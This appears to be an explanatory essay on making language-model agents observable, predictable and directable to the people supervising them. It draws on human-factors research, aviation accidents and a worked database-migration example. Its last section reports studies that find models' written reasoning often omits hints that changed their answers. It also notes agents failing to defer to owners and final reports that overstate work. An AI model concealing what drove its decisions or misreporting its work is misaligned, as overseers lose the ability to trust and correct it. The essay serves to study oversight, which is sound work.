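# Making AI agents team players through observability, directability and common ground

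## Joint cognitive systems and language-model agents

A joint cognitive system consists of people and machines that monitor, plan, diagnose and decide together, for example in a cockpit, control room or operating theatre. Researchers who use the term study the people and machines as one unit. Much of their research concerns automation. They argue that a machine can perform well by itself and still work badly with people, and that it works well with them only if they can see what it is doing, redirect it while it works, and share an understanding of the task with it.

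Engineers and psychologists developed these requirements by studying aircraft, power plants and hospitals. The requirements are now relevant to language-model agents, in which a language model works on a task in a loop, calling tools (a file editor, a web browser, a program that runs tests) and reading their results. A person sets the task and is responsible for the result, but the agent may take many steps without further instruction.

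### Why researchers study the pair

Cognitive systems engineering, the field that took up this question, dates from a 1983 paper by Erik Hollnagel and David Woods. *Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) traces its principles to European studies of human-machine systems in the decade before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Woods's *Cognitive Technologies*, published two years after the founding paper, made the case with a hypothetical computer consultant like those that developers of expert systems (programs that encode a specialist's knowledge) were then building. The user starts a session. The program controls which data the user enters and then offers a solution, which the user accepts or overrides. Its developers judge it by whether its solutions are usually correct. Woods pointed out that this arrangement uses the person as an interface between the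 machine and its surroundings, to fetch data and filter out bad answers. Filtering is hard, and researchers at the time knew very little about how well people do it.

The person is also responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or reject the machine's solution. Woods called this a responsibility-authority double bind. He feared that users would either reject everything or give up the decision altogether, because the consequences of a wrong override could be too serious for them. He quoted a similar complaint that when a circuit-layout program finishes with five wires undone, the engineer must fix them without knowing why the program put the other parts where it did, and must rethink the whole problem from the beginning.

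Woods therefore proposed treating the person and the machine as one system, and calling it effective when they perform better together than either could alone. He cited analyses of an automated monitor that raises alarms for a person to check. The pair could do better or worse than the monitor alone, depending on how readily the monitor raised alarms and on the person's workload and way of monitoring. A buyer cannot predict how well the pair will do from the machine's accuracy alone.

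Hollnagel and Woods later defined a joint cognitive system broadly, according to Sanderson, as one cognitive system (a person or an intelligent device) combined with at least one other cognitive system, or with an object or rule that serves the work. A pilot with a checklist qualifies. Woods also held that researchers cannot study the agents, their tools and the demands of the surrounding world separately and then add up the results. Evidence about a joint system should therefore come from qualified people doing realistic work with representative tools, which is a demanding standard for an experiment.

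In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave them an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time they have to take over, when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. The irony she identified is that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator may be. Software engineers have since recognised the same problem in their own work. Reed (2020), in *When /bin/sh Strikes Back*, showed the first page of Bainbridge's paper at a conference of engineers who keep large computer services running.

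### Automation surprises

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, gathered questions pilots asked about their automated cockpits: "What is it doing now?", "What will it do next?", "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop it?" They describe an automation surprise as a situation in which the automatic flight system does, or fails to do, something in a way the crew did not expect. It arises from a gap between what the crew believe the system is doing and what it is actually doing. Such gaps are most likely where the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, where the crew's mental model of it is incomplete, and where feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak. Crews usually discover the gap from odd aircraft behaviour, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than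 from the displays, and by then there may be little time to recover.

The crash of Turkish Airlines flight TK1951 shows the mechanism in detail. On 25 February 2009 the Boeing 737-800 crashed just short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol, killing five passengers and four crew members. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, reconstructed the approach for the Dutch Safety Board. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late and kept it at 2,000 feet, which left it above the normal descent path. The crew had to descend and slow down at the same time, which required the engines at idle. They selected a new descent mode. The autothrottle, which sets engine power to hold a chosen speed, moved the thrust levers to idle and the display showed "RETARD", both of which matched what the crew wanted.

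"Retard" stood for two modes. In "retard descent", the autothrottle idles the engines for a descent and then normally maintains the selected speed. In "retard flare", used in the last moments of an automatic landing, it holds the levers at idle, pulls them back if a pilot pushes them forward, and no longer maintains any speed. On TK1951, the autothrottle entered retard flare at almost 2,000 feet because the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, falsely read minus 8 feet (Dutch Safety Board, 2010). The autopilot was still flying the approach, and it raised the nose to stay on the descent path as the speed fell.

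The crew knew that the left altimeter was faulty. They were flying on the right-hand autopilot, which has its own altimeter, and Boeing's training material and manuals gave them reason to think this isolated the fault. But the autothrottle always takes its height from the left altimeter, whichever autopilot is on, and neither the training material nor the manuals mentioned this.

For 70 seconds the aircraft did what the crew expected. After that, the speed should have stopped falling and the displayed mode should have changed, but neither happened. Dekker calls these non-events and cites research showing that people find them very hard to notice, especially when a system has so far behaved as expected. The crew were completing the landing checklist during the 30 seconds in which the speed sank below the selected landing speed. The stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column when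 a stall is near, alerted them, but by then they were too low to recover.

The crew's share of the responsibility is debatable. The Dutch Safety Board found that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, because the aircraft was not yet fully prepared for landing as the airline's procedures required, and that they performed the stall recovery incorrectly. Dekker addressed a different remedy, the manufacturer's advice that crews should distrust the machine and monitor it more closely. His reply was that the captain had close to 11,000 hours on the type, and if that was not enough, closer monitoring was unlikely to be. Dekker also concedes that records of what people did never fully settle why they did it, so his account of the crew's beliefs is an inference from their training, manuals and recorded speech. A go-around would probably have saved the flight, but the next crew's display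 would still have used one word for two modes.

### Observability and directability

Seven years before the Amsterdam crash, *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) stated the design rule that this autothrottle violated. Designers must build two characteristics into an automated agent from the beginning. Users must be able to see what it is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the process, and they must be able to redirect it fluently when they recognise a need to intervene. Researchers still dispute whether software should count as a teammate, but these requirements apply either way.

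Christoffersen and Woods added that many joint systems perform adequately only because people adapt to uncommunicative machines. If so, a good safety record is weaker evidence of the machine's quality than it seems. The history of the 737's altimeters supports this. According to the Dutch Safety Board, Boeing and many airlines knew of the altimeter problems but did not consider them a safety problem. Crews had always coped before and mostly did not report the fault.

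Woods and Sarter argued that as a machine gains autonomy, authority and complexity, designers must make it correspondingly more observable, or it will surprise its users. They found that automation turned pilots into managers and handlers of anomalies, who had to know more, while airlines were under pressure to shorten their training. This contradicts the common idea that automation takes over a task and leaves everything else as it was. If that were so, a more capable autopilot would need a smaller display and a less knowledgeable pilot. Trouble in the process also raises the demand for monitoring and communication, so a machine that is awkward to deal with adds the most work when its users have the least attention to spare.

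They define observability more strictly than everyday usage does, as the cognitive work a person needs to do to extract meaning from the available data. They distinguish it from data availability, which only requires that the data be present somewhere, as the word "RETARD" was. Their test for observability is whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting.

Users need to be able to direct a machine as well as observe it. A user who can tell what is wrong with a machine's solution but cannot influence it can only take over manually. Woods and Sarter judged this all-or-nothing switch a poor way to cooperate, on evidence from space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation. Either the machine does the whole job without the person's knowledge, or the person takes over a deteriorating situation without the machine's help. Users need intermediate forms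 of control because they will sometimes want to dictate a sequence of decisions in detail and at other times only to correct the general course.

Research on joint activity, in which two or more parties coordinate because what each does depends on the others, adds two requirements. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argued in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that such work depends on the parties' ability to predict one another. *Ten challenges for making automation a ‘team player’ in joint human-agent activity* (2020), a summary of a related paper from the same group, describes common ground as the framework within which the parties decide and act.

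For an agent and the person it works with, the four terms mean the following:

- Observability is how far a partner can tell an agent's state, progress, knowledge and intentions.
- Predictability is how far a partner can anticipate what the agent will do next and where it will fail.
- Directability is how far a partner can change what the agent is doing while it works.
- Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and know that they share.

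### How a language-model agent runs

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. To do these things, an agent needs a harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls, holds its context and shows its work to the user. The context is everything the model receives in one call: standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request and the record of the work so far. The context window is the limit on the context's length.

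The harness sends the context to the model, which returns text. That text may include a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a request to run the tests in a certain folder. The harness checks the call against its permission settings, runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model replies without a tool call, the harness reaches a time or cost limit, or the person stops the run. Each pass through the loop is a step. A turn is everything between a person's message and the agent's reply, though some products count every step as a turn. A turn may take two steps or several hundred, and one person may have several agents running at once.

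The model retains nothing of the task between steps, so anything it needs later must be in the context again or in a file that a tool can read. When a long task fills the context window, the harness has to drop or summarise older material, and may lose an instruction from the first few minutes.

The harness can show the model's text as it appears, along with each tool call and its result, and the user can inspect the files or records that the tools have changed. Some models also produce reasoning text before they act, which the harness may show in full, in summary or not at all. Under Woods and Sarter's distinction, all of this is data availability. A log of 300 tool calls may contain everything the agent did, but a user who glances at it for ten seconds may not learn that the agent has spent an hour repairing the wrong part of the program.

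How a person can step in depends on the timing of the agent's loop. A pause is a halt that the agent or a tool initiates to get something from a person. One form of pause is an approval request, in which the harness holds a tool call until the person allows or refuses it. An interruption comes from the person, who sends a message or a stop order while the agent is working. A message cannot reach the model in the middle of a step because the harness has already sent the input for that step. The harness must either hold the message until the next step or cancel the current output and call the model again with the message included. A stop order ends the loop, and often the running tool as well, but it does not recall an email that the agent has already sent.

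The comparison with the cockpit is limited because agents are harder to document than autothrottles. An autothrottle has a short list of modes, and its maker can write down what it does in each. Boeing could have added the missing sentence about the left altimeter to its manual. A language model has no such list of modes, and the same request can lead to different tool calls on different runs, so nobody could write a complete manual for an agent.

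*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a Data & Society report on how people supervise today's agents, sets out similar requirements from the user's side. Users need adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control, and the ability to intervene in time. The report reserves "steering" for what users settle before execution begins, such as the task, the constraints and the permissions, whereas directability concerns what they can still change afterwards. It finds that current approaches often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise, so that they risk becoming "liability sponges". Woods described a similar double bind in 1985, involving a computer consultant rather than an agent.

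## Joint activity, interdependence and the ten challenges

The theory behind these requirements began with the study of conversation. In *Using Language* (1996), the psycholinguist Herbert Clark described how much two people must coordinate just to talk. Each has to follow the other while preparing a reply, and they have to settle who speaks next without a script or a leader. Klein and colleagues extended his account to relay races, road traffic and football coaching, and then asked what such coordination would require of a machine.

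### What makes an activity joint

For Klein and colleagues, an activity is joint when the parties intend to work together and depend on each other. Two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are not playing a duet, and two researchers who each write half of a paper and combine the halves at the end have worked in parallel. By this standard, a person who hands a task to a language-model agent, goes away and collects the result has delegated the task rather than taken part in a joint activity. The work becomes joint when the agent needs information that only the person has, or when the person changes their mind halfway.

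Parties to a joint activity enter into a Basic Compact, an often tacit agreement to keep working together and keep one another informed. Each commits to giving up some of their own short-term aims, repairing misunderstandings they notice, and telling the others before dropping out. They do not need a common goal. Drivers on a motorway share no goal beyond arriving safely, but they rely on one another to signal and follow the rules. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving for now.

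A convoy of two cars shows what the agreement does. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who is going somewhere near his house. If Alice has agreed to lead him, she drives more slowly and avoids complicated shortcuts. But suppose a friend arranged the convoy and Bob is not sure Alice agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he may conclude she is lost and go his own way. If he takes a wrong turn, she may conclude he now knows the route and stop looking out for him. Both inferences are reasonable, and a short conversation before they set off would have prevented them.

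Klein and colleagues use the term "interpredictability" for the parties' ability to predict one another, which includes estimating how long the others will take and how difficult they will find the work. Shared routines help because they let each party infer something from what the others don't do. If a colleague always reports a certain fault and hasn't reported it, the fault is probably absent.

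The parties often have to redirect one another without going through a leader. Relay runners, for example, signal to each other when passing the baton, because a coach who tried to tell them exactly when to pass it would confuse them.

Common ground needs continual upkeep because it decays as people see different data and interpret events differently. Klein and colleagues observed one kind of failure so often that they named it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One party believes the other knows something. The other does not know it and does not realize they are supposed to, so they do not ask. The first party then takes the lack of questions as confirmation that the other knows.

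In one flight simulation, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing, which unbalances the aircraft. The captain suspected a faulty gauge and asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. He was managing to keep the aircraft level, though it was hard work, and he assumed the captain already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

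All this coordination takes time and effort. Klein and colleagues distinguish the time spent waiting for one another, the work of handing over, the effort wasted in the old direction before everyone has heard about the new one, and the added difficulty of finding a fault when several parties could have caused it. A language-model agent can waste effort in the old direction whenever a user's correction has to wait for the current step to end.

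Good teams limit the effort that coordination takes. Flight controllers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, for example, listen in on a colleague's voice channel before speaking to them, to judge whether the matter can wait. Signalling less also saves effort, but it makes a breakdown more likely.

### The ten challenges

In their related paper on making automation a team player, Klein, Woods and three co-authors turned this theory into ten challenges for people who build automated agents. They named four requirements for joint activity: a Basic Compact, mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground. They did not sort the challenges under these requirements, and several would fit under more than one. The table shows one reasonable arrangement and keeps the paper's numbering.

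| Requirement | Challenge |
|---|---|
| Basic Compact | 1. An agent must accept the joint goals and its own role, help maintain common ground, and signal when it cannot or will not continue. |
| Basic Compact | 10. Every party must help to keep down the cost of coordinating. |
| Predictability | 2. An agent must model its partners' intentions and actions well enough to tell, for example, when they are in difficulty. |
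| Predictability | 3. An agent must act predictably and be able to predict what its partners will do. |
| Predictability | 5. An agent must make its status and intentions obvious to its partners. |
| Directability | 4. People must be able to adjust an agent's behaviour, and the limits on it, while it works. |
| Directability | 7. An agent must be able to negotiate goals when the situation changes. |
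| Directability | 8. Planning software must treat every plan as provisional, so that people and agents can work it out together. |
| Common ground | 6. An agent must notice and correctly interpret its partners' signals. |
| Common ground | 9. An agent must help direct its partners' attention to what matters without flooding them with messages. |

Most of these obligations run in both directions between person and agent. A progress display helps with the fifth challenge but not the sixth, which concerns what the agent picks up from the person.

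The challenges also conflict with one another. An agent that tries to be transparent by reporting everything it does will overload its user's attention and make coordination take more effort. An agent that adapts to its user's habits becomes harder to predict, and Klein has pointed out that users may then be less willing to adapt to it.

For the fourth challenge, Klein and colleagues favoured policies, meaning limits on an agent's behaviour that people can change while it runs. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so a faulty or malicious agent cannot exempt itself from them. The permission settings in a harness work much the same way.

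### Doubts about machines and the Basic Compact

"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" (2004) does not predict that machines will meet all ten. It says that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make with each other. At best, a future agent might belong to a team as a young child does. It would interpret language literally, anticipate poorly and miss nuance, and its human partners would have to compensate. The paper gives the example of a website that could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on which landmarks the traveller would recognise.

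They describe a simulator study that shows the practical consequence. Pilots programmed altitude limits for an approach to one runway, and air traffic control then reassigned them to the parallel runway. The limits still applied, and a human colleague would have kept them. But the flight computer deleted them when the pilot typed in the new runway, and the only sign was the disappearance of two indications from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed and 12 noticed too late to keep the aircraft within the limits.

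William Clancey, who studied agents as assistants to field scientists, objected to the word "teamwork". He argued that a true collaborator needs a personal project, not just a task. Klein and colleagues sympathised but kept the vocabulary because it might help designers avoid surprises.

Part of their doubt is now out of date. A language-model agent can ask a traveller which landmarks they know and describe the route accordingly, and it can carry an altitude limit over to a new runway if the limit is still in its context. The duty to signal when one cannot continue is harder to meet, because an agent must first recognise that it is failing. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, found that they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. It therefore places them at level 2 of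 a scale from 0 to 5, on which a level 3 agent recognises such situations and hands control to a person.

### Coactive Design

The ten challenges describe a good partner but do not specify what to build for a particular task. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for deciding this, developed during work on robots. The method starts from interdependence, the relationships through which parties manage what each needs, or could use, from the other.

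A party is dependent when it lacks knowledge, skill, ability or a resource that it needs to do an activity competently. A relationship with another party can supply what is missing, but it may also create a new dependency. For example, a guide dog helps a blind person navigate, but the person must then control where the dog leads them. Designers have to provide for these new dependencies too.

Some interdependence is required, or "hard", as when a robot cannot lift a load by itself. The rest is opportunistic, or "soft", as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain or that she is running late. The work goes better with this information, although the others do not strictly need it. Johnson and colleagues believe that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft interdependence, but they offer this as an observation and give no measurements.

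Soft interdependence is also difficult to capture formally. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), which evaluates cooperation between people and AI partners, defines interdependence as a pair of actions by different parties, where

$$\text{add}(a_j^{t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t+k}).$$

Here $a_j^{t}$ is an action by party $j$ at time $t$, and $\text{add}$ is the set of facts the action makes true. $a_i^{t+k}$ is an action by party $i$ $k$ steps later, and $\text{pre}$ is the set of conditions it requires. Handing an onion to a partner who needs one meets the definition. The handoff is constructive if it contributes to the goal and the partners are not just passing the onion back and forth. The definition lets researchers count acts of cooperation in a record of the work, but it leaves out the remark about the rain unless a later action formally requires it.

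Johnson and colleagues' main tool is an interdependence analysis table. The designer lists the steps of a task and the capacities each step requires, then considers ways to divide the work, with one party performing the step and the others supporting. The designer uses colours to rate each party. For the performer, green means it can do the step, yellow that it is not fully reliable, orange that it has some of the capacity but not enough, and red that it has none. For a supporter, red means it cannot help, orange that its help is necessary, yellow that its help would make the result more reliable, and green that its help would make the work more efficient. The designer then swaps the roles and repeats the exercise.

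The colours show where the parties could support each other. The designer chooses which of these relationships to build, and each choice leads to specific requirements. One example is a robot that could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it was able to drive through one. A person could help, but only if they could see the obstacle (observability), their answer changed what the robot did (directability), and the robot reliably asked before it went on (predictability). Its designer, Fong, met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If the person did not answer in time, the robot decided for itself.

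The method aims for as much observability, predictability and directability as the chosen relationships need, and no more, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. It also offers a practical way to decide what belongs in common ground, namely whatever those relationships require the parties to share.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which 26 teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a slow connection. The organisers limited bandwidth to encourage autonomous robots. Johnson's team accepted the penalty for communicating more and won with 52 of a possible 60 points, while the runner-up had 39. The ranking is weak evidence for the method, since the teams differed in many other ways and the winners had invented it.

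Their account of one task, attaching a hose to a tap, is more informative. The team first recorded a successful grasp and played it back as a single automatic script. This kept failing because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator no longer had a chance to. The team then let the operator step through the script and preview each movement. This was still not enough, because an operator who saw a mistake coming could only abort and record a new script. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

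In five runs of the task, the team used about 50 scripts, half of them without intervention, and recovered from all eight script failures. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, but three of the five runs would have failed without the rarely used controls for individual joints. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control might have removed the joint controls.

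### Levels of automation and autonomy

The main alternative to this kind of analysis is a scale of automation levels. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous vehicles were out of reach, so they described ten levels of automation that could provide some of the benefits. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out the action if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

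In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue that later researchers applied this scale far beyond its purpose. Sheridan and Verplank's table filled three pages, described what both the person and the computer do, and applied to a single decision. Most people know a ten-line summary that mainly describes what the computer does. Sheridan later remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than he expected.

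One problem is that "autonomy" has two meanings. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A Mars rover that engineers supervise closely has little of it. An agent that can do a whole job but must wait for approval at each step is very self-sufficient but not very self-directed, so describing its autonomy takes more than one number.

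The order of the levels is also questionable. A computer that only narrows down the options seems less autonomous than one that picks an option, but it may have more influence on the outcome if the person has no other way to find out what the options are.

The more serious objection for designers is that they can't work out from a level what to build or what else will change. If a computer stops offering options and simply chooses one, the person can no longer see the alternatives or control when the choice happens. In a debate with another human factors researcher about such scales, Jamieson and Skraaning add a practical difficulty, recalling a 1985 warning that methods for dividing work between people and machines require large amounts of data on human performance, calibrated to each new design.

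Scales for AI agents have multiplied all the same. The most fully worked out comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Their five levels take their names from the user's role:

- The operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help.
- The collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its work at any time.
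- The consultant gives advice and preferences to an agent that leads the work, but may have to request changes by message.
- The approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
- The observer can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch.

This improves on a list of what the computer does because each level specifies how the user can exert control. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from capability, since developers can still design a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

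Other recent work uses "autonomy" differently. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines it as how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without human help, which is self-sufficiency. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has five levels based on who holds which kind of authority, and maps them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such definitions, includes a scale whose top level, full autonomy, is called "AI as an agent", although most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

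The ordering problem also persists. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes five levels of allowed autonomy. At the first level, an agent carries out small tasks when a person calls it, while at the second it only makes recommendations and people do all the work. The second level allows more autonomy than the first only if influence over decisions counts for more than the power to act.

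The practical case for levels is nevertheless strong. A company cannot analyse every task that its staff might give an agent, but it can set a policy in advance on how much independence agents may have in accounting or customer service. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels for this purpose and requires stricter controls as the level rises. It cites the levels of driving automation as a precedent for basing regulation on such a scale.

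Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. Their test for assigning a level is less convincing. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then gives it increasing help until it reaches a required score. Because this measures how much help the agent needs, a more capable model would move up the scale even if its developers had not changed how it involves the user, although Feng and colleagues wanted to keep capability separate from level.

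A level suits someone who must set limits without knowing what the tasks will be. Interdependence analysis takes more work, and suits someone who knows the task and must decide what the agent should show, when it should pause and what the user can change.

### A database migration

Suppose a wholesaler keeps its customers in a table with one row per account. It asks an agent to move them to a new layout with one record per company, which means merging rows for the same company. Some companies have two rows with the same name and address. The billing manager, who supervises the agent, knows that the second row is for purchases exempt from sales tax, but neither the table nor any document records this. If the agent merges the two rows, the wholesaler will start charging tax on exempt orders.

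| Step | Who can do it | Who can help | What each must see, foresee or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose the new layout | The agent, reliably | The manager, optionally, by mentioning columns that staff use in unusual ways | The manager must see the layout in ordinary business terms and be able to change it. The agent must see her comments before it writes the conversion. |
| Decide which rows to merge | The agent, for most rows, but it lacks the tax rule | The manager, whose help is required | The manager must see examples of rows the agent would merge, foresee that it will pause before merging them, and be able to change the criteria. The agent must see her rule in a form that it can apply to every row. |
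| Convert a copy of the data | The agent, reliably | Nobody needs to | The manager must foresee that the agent will touch only the copy, and be able to stop it. |
| Check the copy | The agent, for row counts and totals; the manager, for whether the bills make sense | Each can catch errors that the other would miss | The manager must see where bills from the old and new data differ, and be able to send the agent back to the merging step. The agent must see which differences she rejects. |
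| Switch the business to the new database | The agent, once the manager allows it | The manager, whose decision on timing is required | The manager must foresee when the switch will happen and when it will become hard to undo, and be able to postpone or cancel it. The agent must see any dates to avoid, such as the monthly billing run. |

The merging step is the dangerous one because the conversion still runs without the rule, the row counts match the agent's expectations, and no error appears. Under the definition in *Who is Helping Whom?*, the agent would not count as needing the manager's knowledge, since the merge does not formally require it. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, the agent is still dependent on her, because it lacks knowledge it needs to do the step competently.

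The case also fits the pattern of a Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. The manager may assume the agent knows about the exempt accounts because it has read the whole database. The agent has no reason to ask about them, and she may take its silence to mean it has dealt with them.

An analyst filling in the table beforehand would probably not know the tax rule either. But they could note that deciding whether two rows are duplicates often takes business knowledge that isn't in the data, and rate the agent as not fully reliable at this step. That rating is enough reason to show the manager some examples. If she misses the problem there, the comparison of bills could still reveal the error, even though she was not looking for it. An agent could draft such a table itself before starting work, but it might well rate itself as reliable at the step where it lacks the rule.

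A single autonomy level fits this job badly. If the manager is an approver, the agent would probably ask permission for the final switch, which looks consequential, but not for the merge, which looks routine. Feng and colleagues list how an agent can tell which actions are consequential as an open problem. If the manager is an operator, she would be more likely to catch the mistake, but she would also have to direct the conversion of the copy, where she has nothing to contribute. A level could still serve as an upper limit, for example by forbidding the agent to switch any live database without permission.

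Her permission would not make the switch safer to reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action and the practical difficulty of rolling it back, not on who authorised it. Once staff have entered a week of orders in the new database, going back means losing those orders or re-entering them by hand. The wholesaler could avoid this by copying new orders to the old database until the first monthly bills have gone out.

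## Observability of an agent's state and reasoning

When the billing manager returns from a meeting, the agent has finished converting the copy of her customer database. The harness has kept a complete trace of the run, with 3,000 lines of reasoning text, tool calls and results. She has fifteen minutes to decide whether the switch can go ahead, but reading the trace would take her two hours at ten words a line and 250 words a minute. Searching it for "tax" finds nothing, because the agent never learned that some customers have a second account for exempt purchases. The trace lists every pair of rows that the agent merged, but it doesn't show which merges were wrong.

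Suppose the harness instead shows her twenty of the merged pairs, with each customer's name and latest orders. She would probably recognise a school or hospital that should have two accounts, and realise within a minute that something was wrong. This display contains far less data than the trace but makes the agent's work much more observable to her. It would not help a programmer who has never heard of these customers, or show the manager whether the agent had touched the live database.

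Observability thus depends on the display, the person using it and the question that person needs answered. Researchers can measure it by how quickly and correctly the person answers the question from the display. The answer must also relate to the state of the process, as Christoffersen and Woods required. A "running tests" status line is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether the agent should have reached the tests by now, or what remains once they pass.

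### Logs, explanations and reasoning text

Software engineers often use "observability" more narrowly, to mean the tools that collect, search and plot signals from a running system. *The perils of outcome-based analysis*, a collection of blog posts by an engineer who works on software deployment, argues that buying these tools isn't enough to provide observability. They help an operator only if the display also reflects how the system works and how operators diagnose faults. The posts borrow a model from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who studied how technicians debugged electronic devices. The model describes a system at several levels, from its purpose at the top to its physical details at the bottom. Operators think about the purpose while things go well but have to explain a fault from the details upwards, so a good display lets them move easily between levels.

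An agent's trace mostly records the bottom level, the sequence of tool calls. The top level, in this case the requirement that customers keep receiving correct bills, may appear only in the manager's first message.

Explainability also differs from observability, because it concerns why a model produced a certain output. Even if the agent explained that it treated two rows as duplicates because they had the same name and address, the manager would still not know how many rows it had merged or how far it had got. She could also catch the mistake from the twenty pairs without an explanation of the model's decision.

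The model's raw reasoning text gives her more data, but it is also long, and it may not mention what actually drove the agent's decisions.

### What each channel shows

Agents offer their users some or all of six channels.

| Channel | What it shows | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Streamed reasoning | The text that the model produces before it acts, as it appears | The text may omit what drove the decision, and on a long run it goes by too fast to read. |
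| Reasoning summary | A short account of the reasoning or of the whole process | It repeats the omissions of the longer text and adds its own. |
| Tool-call log | Which tools the harness ran, with what inputs, and what came back | The agent may have asked for only part of a tool's output, and a tool may return "success" when nothing has changed. |
| To-do list | The steps that the agent has planned and those it has marked as finished | The agent ticks off its own items, and it may do things that are not on the list. |
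| Status message | The current activity, in a line or two | The message may be out of date, and "running" is also true of an agent stuck in a loop. |
| Final report | The agent's account of what it did and achieved | The account may go beyond what the agent's own records support. |

The harness writes the tool-call log, but the model writes nearly everything in the other five, so the same mistake can appear in all five. A user who checks the final report against the to-do list may therefore miss an error that both contain.

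Even the log records messages, which may not match the actual state of the world. In one user study, a participant read in an agent's log that it had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what drove the answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They gave the model a multiple-choice question, then repeated it with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark about what the user believed. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning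 that mentioned it, so length and apparent care did not indicate that the reasoning was complete.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models mentioned hints in the form of someone's opinion 53.9% of the time, one of the lowest rates for any kind of hint. This matters for agents because their users often express opinions.

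A keyword count in the same study found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers, so a user who reads only the answer misses most of these mentions. The exact figures are uncertain, since the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same cases by three different methods.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava object to treating a missing hint in these experiments as evidence of false reasoning. They argue that any text short enough to read must leave out part of a model's computation, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. They replaced each reasoning text that failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those texts had contributed to the answer even though they never mentioned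 the hint.

They also sampled each question 128 times and asked how likely it was that at least one of $k$ reasoning texts would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples in which the model switched to the hinted answer, $c$ is the number of those that mention the hint, and the average is over questions. The fraction is the probability that none of $k$ samples drawn from the $n$ mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 0.9 at $k = 16$, while two other models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern, extra samples made little difference. The main experiments used small models from 2024 and early 2025, but Zaman and Srivastava report that their findings also hold for larger models and for models trained to reason.

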